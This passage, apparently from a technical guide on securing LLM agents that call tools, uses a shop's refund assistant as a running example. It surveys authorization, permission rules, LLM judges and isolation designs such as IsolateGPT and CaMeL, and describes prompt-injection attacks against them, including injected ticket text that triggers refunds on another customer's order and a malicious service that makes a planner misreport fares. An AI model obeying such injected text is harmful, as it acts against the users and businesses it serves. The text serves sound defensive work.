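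- The credentials that identify a host belong to the authorization server that issued them. The host must not use them with another server, and must register again if the tool server changes its authorization server.
- A host that registers automatically must declare whether it is a web application or a program on the user's machine. This prevents some authorization servers from rejecting desktop programs.
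- Automatic registration itself is now deprecated. Hosts should instead publish a document about themselves at a web address and use that address as their identity.
- The specification now explains how to request refresh tokens. A host must not assume that it will get one.
- When a server asks for an additional scope, the host should request a token that combines the new scope with those it requested before.

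The issuer check doesn't yet protect an honest authorization server that leaves its name out of the response. Servers *should* include the name now, and a future version of the Model Context Protocol is expected to require it.

Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. That is probably an advantage, since companies can use their existing login systems and staff. A separate extension, now stable, lets an organization provision MCP servers centrally.

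The rule on combining scopes works against least privilege. If the assistant needs to read mail on Monday and send it on Tuesday, Tuesday's token allows both, and a later ticket that requires only reading may run with permission to send. The rule prevents repeated consent prompts, which users might approve without checking. But the shop then has to limit each task in its own code or request a narrower token for each ticket type.

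The first token can also be too broad. If a server's refusal doesn't name a scope, the host requests every scope in the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol therefore advises servers to publish only a minimal set and request additional scopes when a call requires them.

### Identifying the agent as well as the user

An ordinary OAuth token lets a service check what a user has allowed a program to do. It doesn't necessarily show that the program is an AI agent, or what that agent can and cannot do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding this information through OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth in which a provider confirms who a user is. Their design has three credentials:

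| Credential | What it identifies | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The person | The same information as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | The agent | An identifier, and possibly its capabilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | The permission | References to the other two, the limits of the permission, and its expiry date or a way to revoke it |

The user signs the delegation token. A service that trusts the provider can check that signature, confirm that the two references lead to valid tokens and compare the requested action with the limits. These checks show that the request comes from a particular AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

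South and colleagues give the example of an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal gives it a patient's full record, which includes a video assessment. The agent bases its recommendation on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that the agent did not use all the information. If the agent had presented an agent-ID token that recorded this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

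The three tokens don't prove that the user wants a particular call. If an injected instruction leads the support assistant to propose a refund, the tokens are just as valid as they would be if the user had asked for it. Only the limits in the delegation token then reduce the damage, so it matters how the user writes them.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and databases, from limits on tasks. They recommend enforcing resource limits with machine-readable rules, because ordinary software can apply these the same way every time. A phrase such as "sensitive data" is too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. Users could still describe what they want in plain language, for example by allowing access to one project's folders but not to financial ones. An LLM would translate the request into rules, which the user would review before they took effect.

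This translation is probably the weakest part of the proposal. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors, prompt injection could influence the rules, and old rules may not fit new folders. They leave evaluating the translation to future work. The framework also requires repeated logins, and the identity provider could track which services each agent uses.

The support assistant doesn't need most of this. The shop controls its own payment system, so it can attach the employee's verified identity, the assistant's name and the ticket number to every refund call. The full framework is more useful when an agent deals with companies that have no other way to find out whom it represents.

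### Filtering documents before the model reads them

The same question of authority arises when the host searches a retrieval store. If the host searches with its own rights, a temporary worker's question could bring a confidential document into the context. Instructions telling the model not to reveal confidential information are unreliable, as the AirGapAgent experiments showed.

The host should therefore apply the requesting user's rights before any text enters the context. This takes some work, because the store usually doesn't search the original documents. It searches embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage, while the access rights belong to the documents. Oso notes that the developer has to connect the two, and that this is harder when the documents are in another company's system. One way to do it has four steps:

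1. When the host adds a document to the store, it saves the document's identifier and access rights with every passage.
2. When a user asks a question, the host searches only the passages that this user may read, according to the saved rights.
3. For the best results, the host asks the original system whether the user still has access.
4. It puts the passages that pass both checks into the context.

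The saved rights keep the search fast but may be out of date. Checking every passage against the original system would be too slow, but checking the ten best is usually manageable. The order of the steps also matters, because if the host searched everything before checking rights and the employee could read only two of the ten best passages, the model would receive only those two, even if the store held other useful passages that the employee may read.

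Filtering by the employee's rights is enough for an answer on the employee's screen, but other people read the assistant's emails. Oso gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to share a report with a colleague who is allowed to see only part of it. In the shop, staff but not customers are allowed to read internal notes on recognizing refund fraud. If the model has those notes in its context when it writes an email to a customer, the email could reveal them.

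The host can avoid this by splitting the work. The assistant uses the internal notes while it handles the refund. For the email, the host then starts a new context that contains only the result from `issue_refund` and passages that both the employee and the customer may read.

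## Writing and enforcing permission rules for tool calls

The employee's rights, the assistant's grant and the ticket all allow a refund for the 40-euro kettle. Code in the host still has to compare each proposed call with those limits before the call runs. This policy check happens at step 5 in the path of a tool call.

### The check as an algorithm

```
check(call, session):
    decision, reason = REFUSE, "no rule matched"
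    if the tool is unknown or the arguments break the schema:
        reason = "invalid call"
    else:
        facts = look up the user, ticket, order and past refunds
        for effect in REFUSE, ASK, ALLOW:
            if a rule with this effect matches the call and facts:
                decision, reason = effect, that rule
                stop searching
    if decision is ASK:
        decision = the answer of a person who sees the call
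    log the call, user, ticket, decision and reason
    return decision
```

The host takes the user from the login and the ticket from the session, so the model can't supply either. Rules that refuse come first, so a new "allow" rule can't override them. If a lookup fails because the order database is down, the decision remains REFUSE. When the host refuses a call, it gives the model the reason, and the model can then correct the call or tell the employee. The log should include refusals too, because several on one ticket may point to an injected instruction or to a rule that blocks legitimate work.

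Refusing tool calls by default protects the shop if a developer connects a sixth tool and forgets to write a rule for it, because the model can't use that tool. If the default were to allow calls, the model could use it without any restriction.

The policy check compares a tool name and a few typed values with the shop's records, so the same call with the same facts always gets the same result. It never interprets the ticket's prose. Putting the same rules in the system prompt would take less work, but the model would then read them in the same context as the ticket, and might overlook them or follow a sentence in the ticket instead.

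This works only if every action passes through the check. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this an explicit condition for files, commands, network requests and messages to other agents. If the shop added a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the model might use it to contact the payment service directly, and the rules for `issue_refund` would not apply. A policy check on tool calls also would not have stopped the image address in EchoLeak, because the address was part of the answer on the employee's screen, which isn't a tool call.

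### Four rules for the support assistant

```
1  REFUSE  issue_refund
   if  user.role = "temporary"
   or  ticket.type ≠ "refund"
   or  order.customer ≠ ticket.customer

2  ASK     issue_refund
   if  price > 50 euros  and  within_limit

3  ALLOW   issue_refund
   if  price ≤ 50 euros  and  within_limit

4  ALLOW   read_ticket, get_customer, send_email
   if  call.ticket = session.ticket
```

The host looks up `price` in the order database. `within_limit` is true if the customer's total refunds this month, including this one, are within both the employee's limit and the assistant's. In rule 4, the host fills in the ticket for `get_customer` and `send_email`, because the model has no field for it. The 50-euro threshold is invented.

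An ordinary support employee opens ticket 4417, from a customer who has had no refunds this month. The model proposes `issue_refund` for order 55120, line 1, with the reason `arrived_damaged`. The order belongs to this customer, so rule 1 doesn't match. The price is 40 euros, so rule 2 doesn't match either. Rule 3 does, so the host runs the call.

Next, suppose an injected instruction in the ticket leads the model to propose a refund on order 61873, which belongs to somebody else. The number has five digits, so the call passes the schema check. Rule 1 then matches, and the host rejects the call.

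In a third call, the model proposes a web search for the customer's name and street. No rule covers `search_web`, so the host refuses this and all other web searches by default. If staff need to look up product recalls, a developer can add a rule that allows searches only for product names from the shop's catalogue.

Some of these conditions repeat checks in `issue_refund`. Those checks protect the payment system from every program that calls the tool, whereas the permission rules depend on who is using the assistant and for which ticket. Both should take their limits from the same settings file.

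The rules can't stop every bad tool call. If a customer lies about a broken kettle, rule 3 will still allow the payment. Rule 4 controls who receives an email but not what promises it contains.

### Six ways to give permission

| Permission model | Precision | Effort | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at installation | A whole tool or server | One decision by the user | The user decides before knowing the tasks, and the tool may change |
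| Approval at each call | One exact call | A decision for every call | People stop reading |
| List of allowed tools | A whole tool, for one assistant | A short list from the developer | An allowed tool receives harmful arguments |
| Rules on argument values | Particular values and facts | A developer writes and maintains them | A rule has a mistake or misses a case |
| Rules generated for each task | Particular values for one request | An LLM writes them, and a person may review them | The LLM misunderstands the task or lacks information |
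| Rules learned from past behaviour | Usual values and sequences of calls | A period of recorded normal use | The system refuses rare but valid calls, or allows bad habits |

A list of allowed tools would not have helped with order 61873, because the assistant needs `issue_refund` for its ordinary work. Rules on argument values can distinguish the two refunds, but only if someone anticipates how they differ.

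Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that hand-written rules were adequate while each program had few purposes. For a general assistant, deleting an email may be tidying up in one task and destroying a record in another, and nobody can write rules for every situation in advance. This is a good argument for personal assistants, but a support desk with a handful of ticket types can probably manage with rules like the four above.

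### Rules that a model writes for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, generates new rules for each request. The developer first decides which information to trust, such as the user's request, the date and the list of known email addresses. An LLM receives this information with the tools' documentation and some example policies. For each function, the LLM specifies whether the agent may call it, sets a condition on the arguments and gives a reason in plain language. Ordinary code enforces the conditions. As with AirGapAgent's minimizer, the LLM finishes its work before any untrusted text arrives.

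In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The generated policy forbids `delete_email`. It allows `send_email` if the sender matches `alice`, the subject contains `urgent` and the recipient's address contains `@work.com`. According to the reason attached to the rule, the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the condition also accepts addresses that aren't on the list, even ones at a different domain whose name begins with `work.com`. Someone who reviewed only the reason would approve a rule that the code doesn't implement. Tool descriptions can differ from their code in the same way.

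Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to manage files and email on a Linux machine. They gave it 20 tasks and ran the set five times:

| Policy | Tasks completed on average |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 |
| Fixed rules that forbid only deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed rules that forbid every change | 0.0 |

Under the last policy, the agent completed no tasks because every task required some change. To test security, the researchers added an email that asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only if the task was to do what urgent emails asked. A test with one planted email illustrates the idea but gives little evidence of how well it works.

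A model given only trusted information can't predict actions that depend on untrusted data. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests. The support assistant has a similar problem because the ticket may be the only place that identifies the broken item.

Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deals with this by updating the rules during the task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. It can also include a fallback for a blocked call, which stops the agent, asks the user or returns an error message. A rule for ticket 4417 might be:

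```
allow issue_refund
when { order_id == "55120" and line == 1 }
fallback return "This ticket concerns another item."
```

An LLM writes the first rules from the user's request. After each tool call it decides, without seeing the tool's reply, whether the rules might need to change. If so, it reads the reply and proposes a new policy P′ to replace the current policy P. An SMT solver, a program that can decide whether a logical formula holds for all possible values, then tests this condition:

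`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. If the condition holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion, and either a person must approve it or a setting chosen beforehand must allow it.

Suppose the first policy allows a refund on anything this customer has bought. After the model reads the ticket, Progent can immediately narrow the policy to the kettle, but adding another customer's order would need approval. An injected instruction could still narrow the policy to the wrong item, such as an expensive coffee machine, because the first policy already allowed that refund.

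Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injected instructions in banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful as before, and only 6% of the rule updates on AgentDojo required approval.

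In these tests, the researchers simulated a careless user by setting Progent to approve every expansion. The solver couldn't block anything, so the results don't test its guarantee. The low rates instead reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Its first policy, which it wrote before seeing any untrusted text, was enough to reduce the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's reply may lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver addresses this problem only if the approver sometimes refuses. The paper also notes that Progent does not stop attacks on the text of an answer, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as one that persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product.

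### Rules learned from past behaviour

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from records of normal use. During a trial period, users work with the agent and the system records its tool calls. It then groups similar calls and writes a rule for each group, with a pattern for the arguments and ranges for values such as the time of day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helps merge the patterns. The system also records which tool may follow which.

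Abaev and colleagues give a sample rule that lets a research agent read files between 07:33 and 20:25. They explain that its pattern limits the agent to text files in two folders, `Cars` and `AI`, but the printed pattern contains a third alternative that matches any path without spaces, so the agent can also read text files in other folders. Someone who checked the learned rule against a few forbidden paths would have found the mistake.

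The researchers tested AgentGuardian on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support assistant, both running on GPT-4.1. For each application, they used 60 normal inputs to learn the rules, then tested the rules on 40 other normal inputs and 10 malicious or misleading ones. Across both applications, AgentGuardian missed 2 of the 20 bad inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 normal ones. With so few bad inputs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Some of the bad inputs were also easy to catch, such as an email address with two @ signs.

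In six more normal runs, the model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and AgentGuardian flagged all six. This is an advantage of learned rules, because a developer might not think to write a rule against files that don't exist.

The method assumes that nothing bad happens during the trial period. It also needs enough examples, because with only 10 inputs the patterns became so general that they accepted almost any text. For the support assistant, rules learned in spring might reject the first unusual returns after Christmas. If staff had been refunding too generously, the rules would permit that too.

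### Rules for kinds of tools

Rules written for individual tools need updating each time the list of tools changes. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a framework whose rules apply to kinds of tools instead. It uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that ordinary users and programs can't relax. Each tool gets five labels, which record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they are personal.

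A rule has three lines. This one stops an unverified agent from using sensitive tools, either directly or through another agent:

```
Goal deny
Path agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")
```

The first line can also be `allow` or `ask`. The second describes a route that information has taken, so the host must track data between calls. The third sets conditions on the labels and can also test a tool's arguments.

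With four such rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, while 39.14% succeeded against an agent without protection. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent made more correct calls than the unprotected agent in tasks with one tool (74.73% compared with 70.33%), but fewer in tasks with two (71.34% compared with 79.27%). In a separate test, checking the rules added little delay, 3 to 6 milliseconds on average.

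SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks, in which the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let strangers' text influence a medical record. Asking the user in such cases seems safer.

A more serious weakness is that SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule. One of the printed rules misspells the label `integrity` as `integrality`, though the test results suggest that the software used the right word. In a system that allows calls by default, such a misspelling could disable a protection without anybody noticing. In the shop's system, a misspelling in an "allow" rule would block refunds, and staff would soon complain. A misspelling in rule 1 could still do harm, so developers also have to test that the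 system refuses the calls it should.

### Rules in natural language

A shop manager would probably find it easier to write "Be generous with loyal customers, but ask a team leader about unusual refunds" than to use any of the formats above. South and colleagues see advantages in such plain-language rules. People without technical training can write them, and the rules can describe open-ended tasks that can't be reduced to a list of operations. Formal rules tend to become long and need rewriting for each new system.

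South and colleagues nevertheless consider natural language too unreliable to enforce permissions by itself. In the manager's sentence, "unusual" could refer to the price, the number of refunds or the customer's story. The two halves of the sentence can also conflict. If a loyal customer asks for a third refund in a month, the model should approve it under one reading and refer it to a team leader under another. The model would have to choose between these readings again for each ticket, with the customer's arguments in its context.

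Natural language is therefore better suited to scoping, that is, describing before an assistant starts what it should be able to do. If an LLM then translates the description into formal rules, the manager should also see a few example calls with the decision for each, since a person who can't write a rule may not notice an error in one. Calls that the rules neither allow nor forbid can go to a person, as South and colleagues suggest. For payments, refusing such calls by default is safer, because a busy employee might approve one that an injected instruction produced.

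### Letting a second model judge the calls

Detecting some mistakes requires reading the text. For example, a customer may complain about the colour of a kettle while the proposed refund gives the reason `arrived_damaged`. None of the four rules can detect this, but a second model that compares the ticket with the call might. It might also detect an email that promises a free replacement. The main argument for using a model to judge calls is that no developer can list every such case in advance.

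Progent's results give this argument some support. GPT-4o predicted from the user's request alone which calls a task would need, accurately enough to stop most attacks on AgentDojo. But it did this before reading any untrusted text. A judge that compares the call with the ticket has to read the ticket, so an instruction injected there may mislead both the judge and the model that made the call.

Ji and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in IsolateGPT, an agent system in which one model plans the task and the software flags calls outside the plan. They put malicious instructions in documents the system retrieved. Between 43% and 55% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm, when the instructions reached the planning model, compared with between 3% and 6% when they reached only the isolated models that operate individual tools. IsolateGPT also wrongly flagged 18.31% of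 harmless tasks that needed two tools.

A judge can misread a call even without an attack. DCIChecker's model often changed its answer when the researchers reversed the question, so a developer who relies on a judge should at least ask the question both ways.

The safest arrangement is to let the judge make decisions stricter but never looser. If rule 3 allows a refund and the judge finds something odd, the host asks the employee. If an attacker fools the judge, the refund still has to satisfy rule 3.

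A shop that wants fewer prompts could let the judge answer some of them. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a set of fixed rules, a person or a model can approve exceptions. Each approver has a mandate, which limits in advance what it can approve. The shop could let a judge approve refunds of up to 70 euros and leave the rest to people. A misled judge could then approve undeserved refunds in that range, but it couldn't raise the customer's monthly limit or approve another customer's order.

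### How many prompts a day

Confirmation prompts let the shop handle cases that its rules don't settle, but only if people read the prompts. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permission without a proper review. Kravchenko and colleagues object that mandatory approvals make agents less useful and tire the people who have to give approval.

Suppose the shop's 1,000 refund tickets a month amount to 50 per working day. Each ticket needs four calls, so the assistant proposes 200 calls a day. One refund in five costs more than 50 euros but is within the limit, and reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds. These figures are invented, but they show how much the choice of rules matters:

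| Rule set | What leads to a prompt | Prompts a day | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at installation, or a list of allowed tools | Nothing | 0 | 0 minutes |
| Approval at each call | Every call | 200 | 100 minutes |
| Approval of each refund and email | Half the calls | 100 | 50 minutes |
| The four rules | Refunds over 50 euros | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Generated rules with two updates per ticket | 6% of 100 updates | 6 | 3 minutes |
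| Learned rules that refer rejected calls to a person | 10% of 50 tickets | 5 | 2.5 minutes |

The last two rows use the 6% from Progent's test and the 10% from AgentGuardian's. Those systems did different work, so the shop's own rates could be quite different.

A long series of harmless prompts makes the rare harmful one harder to catch. If one proposed call in 1,000 is harmful, staff who are asked to approve every call will see a harmful one about once every five days, among roughly a thousand harmless prompts. Half of those prompts would be about reading tickets and records, which rule 4 can handle without a prompt. Fewer prompts don't always mean better protection, though, since the first row has none and protects least.

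### What a prompt has to show

The arguments of an `issue_refund` call are an order number, a line number and a reason. An employee can't judge a refund from "58204, 2, arrived_damaged", so the host should look up what these mean:

> Refund 79 euros to Anna Berg for a coffee grinder (order 58204, line 2)?
> Reason chosen by the assistant: arrived damaged. Ticket: 4452.
> The payment is final. Refunds over 50 euros need your approval.

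The host writes this prompt from the shop's records rather than the model's summary, because a model that had followed an injected instruction might describe the wrong refund convincingly. Only the reason comes from the model, and the prompt labels it as such so the employee can check it against the ticket. A prompt for an email would need to show the recipient's actual address and the full text.

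SEAgent's prompts describe the risk and let the user block the call (the default), allow it once, or always allow the pattern. The third choice creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the other rules. This reduces later prompts, but it lets a tired user loosen a policy that was supposed to be mandatory. In the shop, a developer should review the log and change the rules if staff keep approving the same kind of call.

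### Tying approval to the exact call

An approval can also apply to the wrong call. Suppose the host records only that the employee approved `issue_refund`. While the prompt is on the screen, the model changes its proposal from line 2, the grinder, to line 3, a 95-euro blender. When the employee approves the grinder refund, the host refunds the blender instead.

In APPA, each approval therefore covers one call, exactly as the system will execute it, and does not authorize later calls, even identical ones. Santos-Grueiro implements the same idea with a digest, which works like the hash that pins a tool description. The digest covers the action, the user, the version of the rules and the state of the data at the time of approval. If any of these changes before execution, the digest no longer matches and the system refuses to run the action. The system also uses up each permission before it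 runs the action, so nobody can use a permission twice.

Recording only the arguments isn't enough for `issue_refund`, because they don't include the amount. If somebody corrected the price of the grinder from 79 to 97 euros while the prompt was open, the payment would change without any change in the arguments. The shop's digest should include the price, the customer, the ticket and a number that the host accepts only once. After the employee approves, the host looks up the facts again, runs the policy check and compares the digests. If they differ, it shows a new prompt. The host must also send the approved price with the call, outside the fields the model fills in, so that the tool can refuse if the price changes after the comparison.

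For some tools, the same text can have different effects. A command to delete everything in the current folder, for example, removes different files depending on where it runs. Santos-Grueiro's system therefore ties each approval to a specific effect, such as the exact changes to a set of files. In a test with 400 programming tasks, the researcher observed no action running without the required authority. The agent completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 of the others, the system couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 it found no authorization for the effect, and in 35 it ran an authorized action that didn't solve the task.

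## Separating the component that reads untrusted text from the one that chooses actions

Tying an approval to the exact call ensures that the shop pays the refund an employee saw, but it doesn't change why the model proposed that refund. In the support assistant, the model that reads the ticket, the customer's record and the replies from every tool also chooses the next call, so any text in its context can influence any call. The permission rules block the worst results, but a ticket about a kettle can still lead to a refund on the same customer's toaster.

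Injected text also keeps its influence for the rest of the task. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, measured this with an unprotected agent on the AgentDojo benchmark. In tasks with four tool calls, 60.53% of attacks succeeded when the injected text arrived in the reply to the first call, 15.38% for the second, 5.88% for the third and none for the fourth. These groups contained different tasks, so timing may not explain the whole difference. But the model rereads its context before every call, so text that arrives early, like the ticket in the support assistant, has more chances to mislead it.

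A designer can split up this single model by separating the tools from each other, separating reading from acting, or setting the plan before any data arrives.

### A separate model for each tool

Web browsers run websites in separate processes so that one site can't read another's data. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to LLM applications. Each application runs in its own "spoke", with its own LLM and memory. A central hub contains a planner, which is also an LLM, and a memory of the user's conversations with all the applications. Ordinary code carries every message between the hub and the spokes.

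Suppose a user asks the system to email a file from a cloud drive:

1. The hub's planner reads the request and the descriptions of the available applications. It chooses the email application and notes that the drive may have to help.
2. The hub starts the email spoke. With the user's permission, it passes on the request and any data the spoke needs.
3. The email spoke's LLM works out that it needs a file. The spoke asks the hub for that function, without learning which applications the user has installed.
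4. The hub replies with the format for a request and the format for the answer.
5. The email spoke sends its request. The hub compares it with the original plan, asks the user for consent and adds a warning if the plan didn't include this step. It then forwards the request to the drive spoke.
6. The drive spoke checks the format, fetches the file and returns it through the hub, again with the user's consent.
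7. The email spoke asks the user for a final confirmation and sends the message.

If the support assistant worked this way, an instruction in a ticket could mislead the LLM that operates `read_ticket`, but that LLM would have to request any refund through the hub.

The separation also prevents some accidents. In one test, a user told a medical application about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel application to book a flight. Without isolation, the LLM included the surgery in the booking. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission to share the data, and the user refused.

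Wu and colleagues tested 1,598 attacks with GPT-4. They took 1,054 from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which one tool's reply contains instructions to use another tool, and added 544 that tried to steal data from the system's memory. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission prompt, always with a warning. The attack success rate with IsolateGPT would therefore depend on the user, ranging from zero if they heeded every warning to possibly 7.6% if they always clicked "allow".

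IsolateGPT completed the researchers' ordinary test requests as often as the version without isolation, but took longer:

| Request | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No application | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One application | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several applications | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several applications that work together | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

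Wu and colleagues emphasize that the delay was under 30% for about three-quarters of the requests. But a refund needs four tools, and requests that used several applications took about twice as long. The test software granted every permission automatically, so the times don't include the time a person would spend reading the permission prompts. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

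### The hub still reads every reply

In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a ride service called Quick Ride tried to make the LLM add 10 dollars to the fare of its competitor, Metro Hail, and IsolateGPT prevented this. *ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reports a successful attack on IsolateGPT's public code using the same two services.

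In one attack, a malicious service called Quick Ride put an instruction in its reply to a fare request. The spoke passed the reply to the hub, where an LLM read it and reported an inflated fare for Metro Hail, the other service. In another attack, one service's reply made the hub stop before it asked the other for a fare. In a third, Quick Ride's description led the planner to leave out Metro Hail, much as Expedia's plugin once received every travel question.

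Wu and colleagues excluded attacks that stay inside a single application, but they intended to stop such attacks from spreading. The public code isolated the spokes, but one LLM in the hub still read their replies and chose the next call. This weakness also fits the results from Ji and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded far more often when they reached IsolateGPT's planning model.

### Sandboxes and network limits

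The operating system can isolate tools too. A sandbox restricts the files, network addresses and computing time that a program can use. The shop could let the `send_email` server contact only the mail service and let `read_ticket` open only the ticket database, so that a bug or hidden code in one tool couldn't reach the other's data. But a sandbox doesn't take account of what the data means, so it would probably not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because a blind copy can leave through the same mail service as the proper message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a sandbox for code that an agent writes to analyse a database, but warns that private data can still leak through the results of the analysis. Some attackers may also break out of a sandbox or infer data from side effects such as timing. An earlier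 version of *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) excludes both from the attacks its system addresses.

### Two models with different jobs

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern. In this pattern, a privileged LLM takes the user's instructions, plans and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, connects the two.

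The orchestrator can pass information between them in two ways. It can restrict the quarantined model's answer to something that can't contain an instruction, such as a number or a yes or no, or it can store the answer and give the privileged model only a name for it. In the kettle example, the privileged model might have the quarantined one find the order line in the complaint, and the orchestrator would save the result as `$ITEM`. The privileged model then proposes `issue_refund($ITEM)` without receiving its contents, and the orchestrator inserts the value when it runs the call.

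The dual-LLM pattern uses two models to keep third-party text away from the one that has tools. AirGapAgent also uses two models, but it does so to keep private data from the one that communicates with third parties.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include the dual LLM among six design patterns that follow one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. The patterns enforce this to different degrees:

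| Pattern | What it permits | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Text in a result can't influence any action | The model can't use what it finds, or handle requests that the list leaves out |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any data | Text in the data can't add or replace a call | The text can still change an argument, such as the body of an email |
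| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and code or another model combines the answers | One document can't affect how the system treats another | A document can still cause its own misclassification, and many tasks don't split up this way |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles references to text that only a model without tools has read | Untrusted text can't reach the model that plans | The quarantined model can still produce a false or harmful value |
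| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Text in the data can't change the program | The text can still change values, and the model has to foresee every step |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request from the context after choosing an action | The request can't influence how the model words the result | The model still reads the request when it chooses the action, and the answer can't use details from it |

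A designer can combine these patterns. For example, the shop could use map-reduce to sort 40 new tickets by type. A separate model would read each ticket and return one type from a fixed list, so a malicious ticket could cause its own misclassification but couldn't affect how the other 39 are sorted.

The right pattern also depends on who writes the untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture shop's chatbot, where customers type directly to the model. They suggest an action selector, which compares each request with a list of permitted ones, and context minimization. They also consider a classifier that rejects off-topic questions, but a customer could get past it by adding a furniture question to an unrelated one. In the support assistant, an employee writes the request and the customer's text arrives later as data, so the pattern needs to protect the choice of actions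 from that data.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) follows the code-then-execute pattern. A privileged model writes a program, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and a special interpreter runs the program and controls where each value may go.

The kettle refund shows how this works. "Deal with ticket 4417" is too vague a request, because the privileged model can't read the ticket to find out what it is about. But the employee has already marked the ticket as a refund case, and the host can pass this on. The model might then write this program, given here in simplified form:

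```
ticket = read_ticket(4417)
record = get_customer()
item   = reader("Which order line is the complaint about, and why?",
                ticket, record,
                returns = {order_id, line, reason})
result = issue_refund(item.order_id, item.line, item.reason)
if result.status == "paid":
    send_email(template("refund_paid", result.amount))
else:
    refer_to_employee(result.status)
```

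The system runs it as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the whole program before anything opens the ticket. No sentence in the ticket can add a line to it.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first two lines. It stores the ticket and the customer's record under their names and doesn't show either to the privileged model.
3. At `reader`, the interpreter gives both texts to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and has to answer in three fields. For the kettle it returns order 55120, line 1 and `arrived_damaged`.
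4. The interpreter attaches a capability to every value. A capability is a tag that limits what the program may do with the value. The tag on `item` shows that a customer's text influenced it, and the tag on `record` shows that the data is private to this customer.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with the shop's policy. The policy could allow `issue_refund` to use an item from the ticket only if the order belongs to that customer. It could also forbid any call that passes `record` to `search_web`. (The next section explains what happens to the tags when a program combines values.)
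6. After a successful payment, the program fills in a fixed email template with the amount. The quarantined model doesn't write any part of the message.

Suppose the ticket contains an injected instruction to send the customer's record to a stranger. The quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can only fill in an order number, a line number and one of four reasons. The program contains no code that would send the record anywhere, and the privileged model never reads the instruction.

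If a step fails, the host shouldn't copy the error text into the privileged model's context when it asks for a new program, because that text may quote the ticket. A fixed code such as "reader found no order line" is enough for the model to plan again.

### ACE: planning without tool descriptions

The privileged model has to know which tools exist to write the program above. If it learns this from the tools' descriptions, a malicious description can reach it even though the ticket can't. ACE, which Li and colleagues propose in response to their attacks on IsolateGPT, plans without reading any tool descriptions. It is named for its three stages, Abstract, Concrete and Execute.

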